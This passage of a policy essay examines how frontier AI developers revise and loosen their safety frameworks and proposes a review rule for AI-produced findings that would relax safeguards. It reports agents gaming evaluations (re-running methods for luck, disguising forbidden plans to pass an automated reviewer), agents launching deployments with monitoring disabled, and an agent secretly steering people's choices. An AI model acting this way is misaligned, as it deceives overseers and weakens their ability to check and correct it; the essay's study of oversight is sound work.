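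Anthropic has set itself a stricter rule for models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. It may change the details of its protections but says it will keep them "equally or more robust", though nobody outside the company has to agree that a replacement is as robust as the original.

Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and says it will strive not to make a goal less ambitious simply because the company cannot reach it. This commitment depends on the company's motive, and a company that wants to drop a goal can usually find another reason.

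### Eight revisions of one policy

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since its first version in September 2023. The table sorts the main changes into loosening and tightening, in the ordinary sense of those words. Anthropic's changelog does not make this distinction.

| Version | Loosened | Tightened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six; stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards | Added a threshold for models that speed up AI research; required reports on capabilities and safeguards |
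| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level in advance | Added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the threats its security must stop | Nothing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the unconditional pledge not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards | Required risk reports and a published roadmap |
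| 3.1, April 2026 | Nothing clear | Nothing clear; mostly clarifications |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Unclear; redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Guaranteed full risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance; narrowed the definition of automated AI research | Required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a report |

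Five of the eight revisions loosened something, and four of those five also tightened something else. For those four, asking whether the new version as a whole reduced safety would have given no clear answer, so a reviewer would have had to assess each change separately, as the NRC requires for unrelated changes to a plant.

Anthropic doubled the interval in version 2.0 after finishing its latest evaluations three days late, a lapse it disclosed (Anthropic, 2026). It explained that short deadlines led to rushed and poorer tests. That explanation is plausible, and the NRC made a similar argument when it relaxed a rule that operators were not following as written. But a company could also give that explanation to get rid of a deadline it disliked.

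Like a new evaluation method, the narrower definition in version 3.4 affects when other rules apply without changing any safeguard. A model can cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research by helping to double the overall rate of AI progress. Suppose progress would otherwise have fallen to half its usual rate, and AI tools bring it back to normal. The tools have doubled the rate compared with a world without them, but Anthropic now says this would not count because the trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. The threshold determines when Anthropic must consider delaying a model and when it must seek outside review of a heavily redacted report, so the narrower definition postpones both requirements.

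### The insider exclusion of May 2025

Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards are meant for models that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They include protection against theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters.

Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covered all insiders except highly sophisticated employees working under the influence of a foreign state. Version 2.2 made the standard easier to meet by excluding all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote and published it on the day it took effect. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the ASL-3 safeguards.

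Anthropic's reason was that the weapons threat comes from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model. It argued that this is more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that gets past the filters, than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable. The point about how few employees could steal the weights is weaker, because a single thief could pass them on to many people. A reviewer with the power to refuse might still have accepted the change, but Anthropic would have had to answer that objection first.

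### Dropping the pledge to pause

In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks "below acceptable levels". On 10 February 2026 it said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of the policy, which replaced that commitment.

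In its announcement, Anthropic said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

Anthropic describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The world might then be less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

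This argument against pausing alone holds if a cautious developer does a lot for safety by staying at the front and its own models add little danger. Anthropic is poorly placed to judge either condition because it has a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic also withdrew its pledge before anyone could see how the pledge would work in the situation that supposedly made it harmful, which weakens the argument.

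GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, is more favourable in its assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also values the new reports and roadmap, although they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. Its main worry is that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

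Supporters of the change also deny that the old pledge was ever binding. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum defending the rewrite, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This is a good answer to the charge that the company broke its word, but even a pledge that a company can withdraw constrains it somewhat, because it has to withdraw the pledge in public and explain why.

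Anthropic still makes two conditional commitments to delay, both only for "highly capable" models, those past the threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs.

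A competitor close behind Anthropic would end the first commitment, and if that competitor also had weak safeguards, the second would not apply either. When neither commitment applies, the policy does not require Anthropic to pause. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing, and since April 2026 the policy has explicitly allowed it to.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company rewrote in April 2025, sets two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also reduce the risks during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

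The 2025 rewrite included a clause specifically about loosening. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. OpenAI said it would first do four things:

- confirm that the risk landscape has really changed;
- tell the public that it is changing its requirements;
- judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase" the total danger of severe harm;
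- keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

As written, this treats loosening more strictly than Anthropic's amendment procedure does, because it sets conditions that apply only to weaker requirements and promises public notice. But OpenAI decides whether each condition holds, and the third becomes easier to meet as the rival becomes more careless. Suppose, on an invented scale of risk, that the rival's system adds 100 units and OpenAI's adds 1. If OpenAI drops a safeguard and its own contribution rises to 3, the total goes from 101 to 103, an increase of about 2 per cent, which OpenAI could call not meaningful. If the rival's system added only 10 units, the same tripling of OpenAI's contribution would raise the total by about 18 per cent. The NRC does not let an operator accept higher doses because another plant has started to leak.

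The clause follows similar reasoning to Anthropic's later change, though OpenAI kept its requirements until a rival acted and Anthropic withdrew its pledge before one did. Fortune (2025) reported that critics focused on the clause and on the replacement of mandatory tests of whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy with voluntary consideration. On the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the new framework was not "much of a commitment" and complained that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

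The missing response mattered sixteen months later, in August 2026, when OpenAI said that its coming model, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic had also revised its insider rule just before first applying it. Some revision is sensible when a model approaches a threshold, because developers learn most about the threshold then, but that is also when the company has the most to lose from a strict rule.

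### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework, published in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The latest, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), strengthened at least one safeguard. For misuse risks, the company now aims for a security level that adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis. Anthropic had loosened its requirement for protection against insiders a year earlier. The comparison is rough because the two standards do not cover exactly the same models, but it shows that two companies can reach opposite views on the same attacker when nobody reviews their standards together.

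The April 2026 version also added a section on governance, nearly two years after the framework first appeared. According to the same analysis, the new section is thin and the framework still depends on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, requires a large developer to review its safety framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The same rules apply whether the change weakens or strengthens a safeguard, and neither kind of change needs prior approval.

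The duty to justify changes still has some value. Under SB 53, a Californian developer must publish its justification within a month, whereas a nuclear operator may wait nearly two years before sending the NRC a summary of a change it made without prior approval. But an NRC inspector can dispute the operator's argument under criteria written into the rule. SB 53 sets no standard for the justification, so a developer can comply with a poor one.

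The duty may also not apply to the document that people watch. Anthropic says it deals with SB 53's requirements in separate compliance frameworks, not in its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI also has a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. A company could therefore weaken its voluntary framework without owing California an explanation, as long as it did not change the legal document. San Onofre's flow model fell outside the NRC's rule on methods in much the same way. Anthropic did explain version 3.0 of its policy on the day of its release, so the gap has not yet left a major change there unexplained.

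The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, also relies on notice. Companies that signed its safety chapter agreed to keep a changelog explaining how and why they had updated their frameworks, and to give the EU's AI Office each update within five business days of confirming it, so the office receives the text after the company has made its decision. As in California, the notice requirement is the same whether an update strengthens or weakens the framework.

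### Approval for the training run itself

All of these rules govern changes to a document or a safeguard. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed a rule for training itself. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it should require structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.) Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, as already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

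OpenAI's proposal needs no test of whether a change would reduce safety, because a training run stops unless somebody has justified it. The safety case has to cover training methods, the isolation of the model and the monitoring of its behaviour, so a proposal to loosen any of these goes to the same reviewers as the rest of the plan. Under 50.59, by contrast, an operator may keep running its plant and needs approval only for certain changes.

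*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by Bu Shuqing on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the steps in the guidelines. After the training team writes its safety case, a member of another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, to which the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, OpenAI must start its plan for pausing every related run.

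This last step addresses the drift that was a problem under the nuclear rule. The approval ends when its justification no longer holds, much as a chemical plant's permit to bypass an alarm expires at the end of the shift.

The individual veto makes the review lean towards stopping. Suppose each of three reviewers would spot a dangerous plan half the time, independently of the others. The plan gets through only if all three miss it, which happens with probability

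½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8.

If each of the three reviewers would wrongly reject a safe plan one time in ten, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. A company that accepts those odds gives up many safe plans for the sake of caution. The reviewers are not really independent, though, since they read the same safety case and work for a company that wants the model. The dissenting report helps because it gives them a second account of the risks, even if a colleague wrote it.

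OpenAI has since put part of this into practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and again before it goes to customers. The company was also holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had not met its standards. OpenAI describes oversight more loosely, saying that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them.

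The proposal is strict about who must agree to a training run, but every approver is inside OpenAI, which can also amend the guidelines and expects to. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure the guidelines would be enough but thought them "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully carried them out. He also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. If that body could refuse a safety case, OpenAI would need outside agreement before a training run, although the developers would still have set up the body themselves.

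## AI-produced findings that would relax a safeguard

AI systems now do much of the work of producing the evidence that OpenAI's proposed safety cases for training runs need. When that evidence suggests that a precaution is unnecessary, somebody has to decide how far to trust it, which depends on the mistakes AI systems make. Researchers have studied those mistakes more closely than they have counted findings of this kind.

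### How much research AI systems do

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale used, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" means AL4, where the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, and no area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

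Anthropic based these estimates on Slack messages and other internal records. It acknowledged that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar shift. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. The company said it now had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

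OpenAI calculated its success rates only from tasks whose outcome it could establish. That is sensible, but it leaves out the kind of task that matters most here. If an agent reports that a safety test adds nothing, it may be years before anyone learns whether the agent was right.

Both companies' figures measure work, not how many research findings the agents produced or how many were wrong. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

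### Research with a score to aim at

AI systems do best when a computer can measure success. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and some of its problems are of this kind because public tests already exist for many known failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, try to fix ten of these failures in much smaller models. The failures included deception and telling users what they want to hear.

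Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The agents never saw the test questions. For each test, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

*share closed* = (*new score* − *old score*) / (*perfect score* − *old score*).

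It then combined three to five tests using a geometric mean, which lowers the score for uneven results. If a method closes 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and 10 per cent on a third, the ordinary average is 57 per cent, but the geometric mean is 40 per cent. If it closes none of the gap on the third, the geometric mean is zero. Like a nuclear operator under 50.59, an agent could not offset a failure in one place with an improvement elsewhere.

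For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on another test that the agents did not know about. Chen and his co-authors compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The people's ideas covered seven of the failures, and on each of those the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

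A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent, as cheating. In 26 of them, an agent re-ran an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would raise its score. In others, an agent built training data that imitated a test, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the 39 was among the winning methods that Chen and colleagues reported.

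Re-running would do more harm if the agent were checking whether a model is safe. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5 per cent chance of passing a hazard test by luck. If an agent runs the test 20 times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A reviewer who saw only a passing run, rather than all 20, would be badly misled.

### Research without one

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that could not be graded automatically. They took the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and time on specialised processors to answer each question. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results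 as conference reviewers would.

The agents did almost all of the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. The researchers still rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had much the same faults.

The agents began with reasonable ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and abandoned them when they did not work. They presented these weak negative results as substantive findings. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

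In the other project, the agent's task was to design a detector that warns when a model meets data unlike its training data. After a few signals from inside the model failed to help, the agent concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The detector would have been a safeguard, so the agent's mistaken conclusion was in effect an argument against building one.

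Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. The agents tended to drop their more marketable claims in favour of negative ones. That is usually a good habit in a researcher, but an honest negative result from a weak experiment can still be wrong.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had spent months on their own answers, knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and his co-authors plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better. Their results don't contradict Chen's, since Chen's agents could see from a score when they were wrong, while Kirgis's agents had to judge for themselves. Most findings about whether a safeguard is necessary also have to be judged without such a score.

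### Who checks the results

Expert review worked in the Kirgis study, but grading took days per paper, which was one reason the researchers studied only two papers. Software companies have already had work arrive faster than people can check it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes, from January 2024 to April 2026, at a software company that had set out to double its engineers' output with AI. Output per active developer roughly doubled, and so did the number of changes each reviewer handled. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 per cent to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 per cent to 84 per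 cent.

The share of changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39 per cent to 21 per cent, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. These figures come from one company with generous access to AI tools, and code is easier to check than research. But if a rule required human approval for every finding that would relax a safeguard, overworked reviewers could likewise comply by approving without comment.

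AI reviewers could do some of the review work, since they can already rerun published work. AI systems went from reproducing about 20 per cent of the results in a benchmark of published papers in 2024 to nearly all of them 15 months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The AI has the original code and data in that benchmark, so rerunning them would expose a wrong calculation but not a badly chosen experiment.

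AI reviewers make useful judgements about quality, but their judgements resemble one another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared them with human reviewers of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Of the criticisms that only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8 per cent were correct. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for two human reviewers. Agreement among three AI reviewers that a test is redundant is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three people.

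In the Kirgis study, the agents' own AI reviewer found many of the faults that the human graders later raised, and it never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of changing the research. Since both papers were bad, the study doesn't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

Outsiders may eventually do some of the checking. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to its own employees'. They would still have to choose what to read. Anthropic's system for reviewing its agents' conduct flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

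### Four kinds of loosening finding

**A test or check is redundant.** At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat while human review declined. The researchers note that this measure misses many defects and that a growing volume of changes can hide a rise in the number undone, so a manager who concluded that the lost reviews were unnecessary could be wrong.

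An AI-produced result in the Chen study could be read in a similar way. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65 per cent on an audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures that the agent was trying to fix, and the study warns that the result does not apply to alignment as a whole, so a hasty reader would be wrong to conclude that most of the full training is dispensable.

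**A model falls below a danger threshold.** In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated AI research. The model did so well on most of the company's autonomy tests that they could no longer show this, so the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, cited evidence in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that surveys like this give poorly calibrated answers. It also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

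People made that judgement, but agents could soon write such an assessment. It would be an awkward case for a change rule, because a model that stays below a threshold keeps its existing safeguards and the developer avoids adding stronger ones. A direction test that compared the safeguards before and after would detect no loosening.

**An AI agent may find that a filter does more harm than good.** The varenicline trial gave the FDA this kind of evidence about a warning. With an AI system's filters, the harm is much easier to measure than the benefit. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1,000 harmless requests a day and prevents one serious misuse every four years on average. An agent that analysed a month of records would count about 30,000 needless refusals and have about a 98 per cent chance of seeing no serious misuse. Its data would be accurate, but one month is far too short to measure the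 benefit.

**A threat is rarer than assumed.** Anthropic's 2025 case for excluding more insiders from its security standard rested partly on such a claim. Its monitoring figures could support a similar argument. In August 2026 its monitor blocked over 20,000 of its agents' decisions before they took effect. The agents made more than a billion decisions, so the monitor blocked only about one in 47,000, which might make it seem hardly necessary. That rate also leaves out any harmful actions the monitor missed, so it could understate the threat.

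### The argument for checking them harder

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), written for the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the closest published argument for unequal scrutiny, although it does not propose a rule. It considers a developer that uses AI agents to help show that its next model is safe, and argues that the resulting assessment could be persuasive but badly wrong even if the agents are not deliberately sabotaging the work.

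Their argument begins with tasks that people judge poorly, such as deciding whether good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour in use. If developers train agents on human approval of such work, the agents learn to produce what looks right to a reviewer, and the remaining errors are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, which reviewers don't think to look for. In most fields later experiments expose such errors, but an over-optimistic safety assessment can lead a developer to release a dangerous model, which may cause harm before anyone finds the mistake.

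This reasoning favours stricter checks on reassuring results, much as the quarry manager needs permission only to raise the speed limit. A research system could also slant its own results. That would strengthen the argument, but Bowkis and colleagues don't rely on it.

They also warn against treating agreement as proof. Suppose ten papers conclude that a model is safe, and each has a one in five chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If the only possible error is a shared assumption that has a one in five chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in five. Agents built on the same model and trained on the same data are likely to share assumptions.

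The Kirgis study suggests a further reason. Many loosening findings are negative results, such as "this test caught nothing that the others missed", and a weak experiment produces negative results easily. Suppose a release test catches a fault that all the other tests miss in one model out of 50. An agent looks at the last 20 models. The chance that it finds no such catch is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67 per cent,

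so it would wrongly call the test redundant two times out of three. It would need about 150 models to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the test do its job.

Suppose agents examine 100 tests in this way, and that ten are redundant and the other 90 are as useful as the one above. The agents would correctly report the ten as redundant and wrongly report about 60 of the other 90. About six out of seven findings of redundancy would be wrong, even without any cheating or faulty code.

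A finding that a hazard exists is usually easier to check. If an agent reports that a model gave instructions for making a poison, a reviewer can read the instructions. If an agent reports that it found nothing, the reviewer has to consider everywhere it might have looked. (Some negative results support a precaution, for instance that a new filter does not make a model less useful, so the two categories don't match exactly.)

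Bowkis and colleagues propose remedies that apply whether a finding would relax a safeguard or tighten it. For example, an agent could condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check properly. The EBA's draft rule on how banks test their models does treat relaxing and tightening differently, but it covers changes to the tests, not the research a bank might cite to justify them.

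### Objections

Bowkis and his co-authors want a calibrated assessment, meaning one whose stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Checking some kinds of findings more closely than others works against this. Suppose agents produce 100 reassuring findings and 100 alarming ones, and ten of each are wrong. If reviewers examine only the reassuring ones and remove half of the errors, five wrong reassuring findings remain, along with ten wrong alarming ones. Anyone who adds up the remaining findings will slightly overestimate the danger.

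Reviewers can partly correct for this if the record shows which findings someone has checked. Otherwise the errors could lead to unnecessary safeguards, which can last a long time, as the drug label example showed. A needless filter might also hinder safety researchers who use the same models.

Another objection is that the same finding can improve safety in one respect and reduce it in another. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that consistency training can make a model less inclined to flatter users but can also reinforce bad tendencies the model already has. If an agent reported only the first effect, its finding would look like a safety improvement and, under unequal scrutiny, would escape review. For this reason, the researchers had the Sonnet 5 agent work on all ten failures together and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. A reviewer would need similar tests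 for side effects before accepting that a finding only tightens safeguards.

Whether a finding would relax or tighten a safeguard may also be a poor guide to how reliable it is. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can verify the answer, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. If an agent shows that two hazard tests contain the same questions, anybody can confirm it in minutes, and dropping one of them needs little review. If an agent argues from scattered evidence that a new kind of threat is likely, experts might spend weeks checking the finding, even though it supports more caution. On this view, reviewers should spend more time on findings that are harder to verify and on those where a mistake would do more harm.

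That criterion is better in principle, and it agrees with the earlier formula for when prior approval is worthwhile. But somebody has to apply it to each finding, and judging how hard a claim is to verify can itself be a fuzzy task. Asking whether a finding would remove a precaution is cruder but often quicker, and it covers most cases where a mistake could cause harm before anybody noticed.

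## A change rule for AI-produced findings, worked through

A developer applying this test would also have to decide what counts as a safeguard, who applies the test and what happens afterwards. The rule below is hypothetical, with parts taken from the rules for nuclear plants, drug labels, chemical plants and bank models. It is written for an invented AI developer that releases 40 models a year, including updated versions, and whose agents produce 1,000 findings a month.

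### The register

The developer begins by writing a register of its safeguards, which serves as the baseline, as the safety analysis report does for a nuclear plant. Each entry names the safeguard, the harm it should prevent, the evidence that it works, the conditions on which that evidence depends, and one person responsible for it. An entry might record that two biologists spend a week trying to get dangerous instructions out of every new model, and that the developer introduced this test after a model passed an automated test but later gave such instructions. Anyone who wants to drop the biologists' test then knows they have to show that this problem is solved.

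The register also covers the thresholds and evaluation methods that decide when a safeguard applies. San Onofre's safety analysis report left out the flow model, so the criterion on methods did not apply to it. Thresholds need careful wording, because a finding that a model falls below one can keep it from getting stronger safeguards without removing any it already has. To prevent this, the developer can give every new model the stronger safeguards unless reviewers have accepted an assessment that puts it below the threshold. The assessment is then a request to loosen safeguards. Reviewers would then waste time on plainly harmless models, so the developer would want a short form for small ones.

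Some safeguards are habits, such as having a person review code changes, and the share reviewed can fall without anyone deciding to lower it. The register should therefore record the level at which each safeguard operates, so that a drop counts as a change. The precedent is the NRC's "de facto" changes, where a plant no longer matched its report.

### The gate at the safeguard

Agents may circulate any finding inside the company, including a finding that a precaution is useless, and colleagues may cite it or build on it without permission. They need permission only to alter something on the register. The nuclear rule works in much the same way. An operator's engineers can study what they like, and 50.59 applies when the operator wants to change the plant, its procedures or the analysis in its report.

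*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI testing group Apollo Research, includes weakening the oversight of AI agents among the decisions a company could reserve for people. According to the study, Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but has not said which. The register would supply a list of such decisions.

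A written rule doesn't stop an agent that has the access to change a setting. Pistillo and colleagues point out that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. The developer would therefore let only a few people alter a registered safeguard and have software compare the actual settings with the register every day.

### Sorting a proposed change

Screening consists of five questions about the proposed change:

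1. Does it remove a registered safeguard, weaken it or apply it less often?
2. Does it alter a threshold, definition or default that decides when a safeguard applies?
3. Does it replace a method of evaluation with one that shows more spare margin?
4. Does it affect how any other safeguard works?
5. Does it undo a condition on which the evidence in the register depends?

If the answer to any of these questions is "yes" or "cannot tell", the change is treated as loosening and needs prior approval. The fourth question is for cases like the Geismar valves, which removed no safeguard but cut a reboiler off from its relief valve. The fifth is for cases like the quarry's heavier trucks. As under 50.59, a tightening change cannot offset an unrelated loosening one, so the sorter answers the questions separately for each change.

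Treating a change as a loosening when its effect is unclear comes from the EU's rule on bank models, which puts doubtful changes in the strictest category. The NRC's 1999 revision instead let operators proceed when an evaluation left them unsure. The stricter approach suits AI research better, because developers will often be unable to tell whether a change reduces safety, and could otherwise use that doubt to justify almost any change. It also makes more work, since some harmless changes will need approval.

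The people or agents who produced a finding should not sort the change that relies on it. Edison did its own sorting at San Onofre, after specifying a design that would need no approval. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose audits that exclude anyone who contributed to the work or supervised it, and the same exclusion would suit sorting. For an AI-produced finding, it has to cover other agents running on the same model, because they may make the same mistake. An AI system built on a different model could sort the change first, and a person outside the research team would then sign the result.

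### The route for tightening

A tightening change takes effect at once. Whoever makes it tells the reviewers the same day, and the reviewers can reverse it. The FDA handles new drug warnings this way. Like the FDA, the developer would ask for some evidence, because needless safeguards use up money and attention. One example that a colleague can reproduce would be enough. If reproducing the harm would be dangerous, a plausible account of how it could happen would also be enough. An agent's unexplained estimate that a risk has risen would not be enough.

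Every new safeguard also gets a review date, perhaps six months later, a step missing from the FDA's rule on warnings. Until that date the safeguard is on trial, and the developer can withdraw it by giving notice and reasons. A moving baseline therefore no longer deters developers from adding safeguards, as it did the quarry manager. To limit abuse, someone whose work the safeguard does not slow down must record why the evidence for it failed, and nobody may cite a safeguard on trial as a reason to drop a permanent one.

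If the date passes without a decision, the safeguard stays in place and moves to the top of the reviewers' list. A chemical plant's permit to bypass an alarm lapses if nobody renews it, but that restores protection, whereas letting the safeguard lapse would remove it.

### The route for loosening

A change that loosens safeguards needs prior approval, and the reviewers' silence never counts as consent. Before they decide, someone independent must replicate the decisive experiment and a person must read the evidence.

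The replicator should start from the question, design a new experiment and try to find a case in which the safeguard makes a difference. Running the same code again is not enough, because it can repeat a flaw in the original experiment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" when testing whether a model secretly pursues goals of its own. The model could infer from the name what the test is for, and it could do so again if the same files were rerun.

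*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) would go further and treat every safety result as provisional until it has survived hostile attempts to break it. That is a sound standard for belief, but the company doesn't have the capacity to apply it to each of the developer's findings. The rule requires replication only when somebody wants to rely on a finding to loosen a safeguard.

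Having a human read the findings is a weaker check than it sounds. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which 86 per cent of people's choices matched the option their AI agent had secretly been set to favour. They do not say how often people would have chosen that option unaided, so the agent may have caused only some of those choices. Still, the human reader should see the raw results before any agent's recommendation, and write down a reason for the decision.

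The developer could also check whether the person proposing the change understands the finding. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to an independent auditor without AI help, as in a thesis defence. If they can't, any release that depends on the work would stop until they can. Someone can understand an experiment and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, so the finding would also need to be replicated.

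### Splitting and the running total

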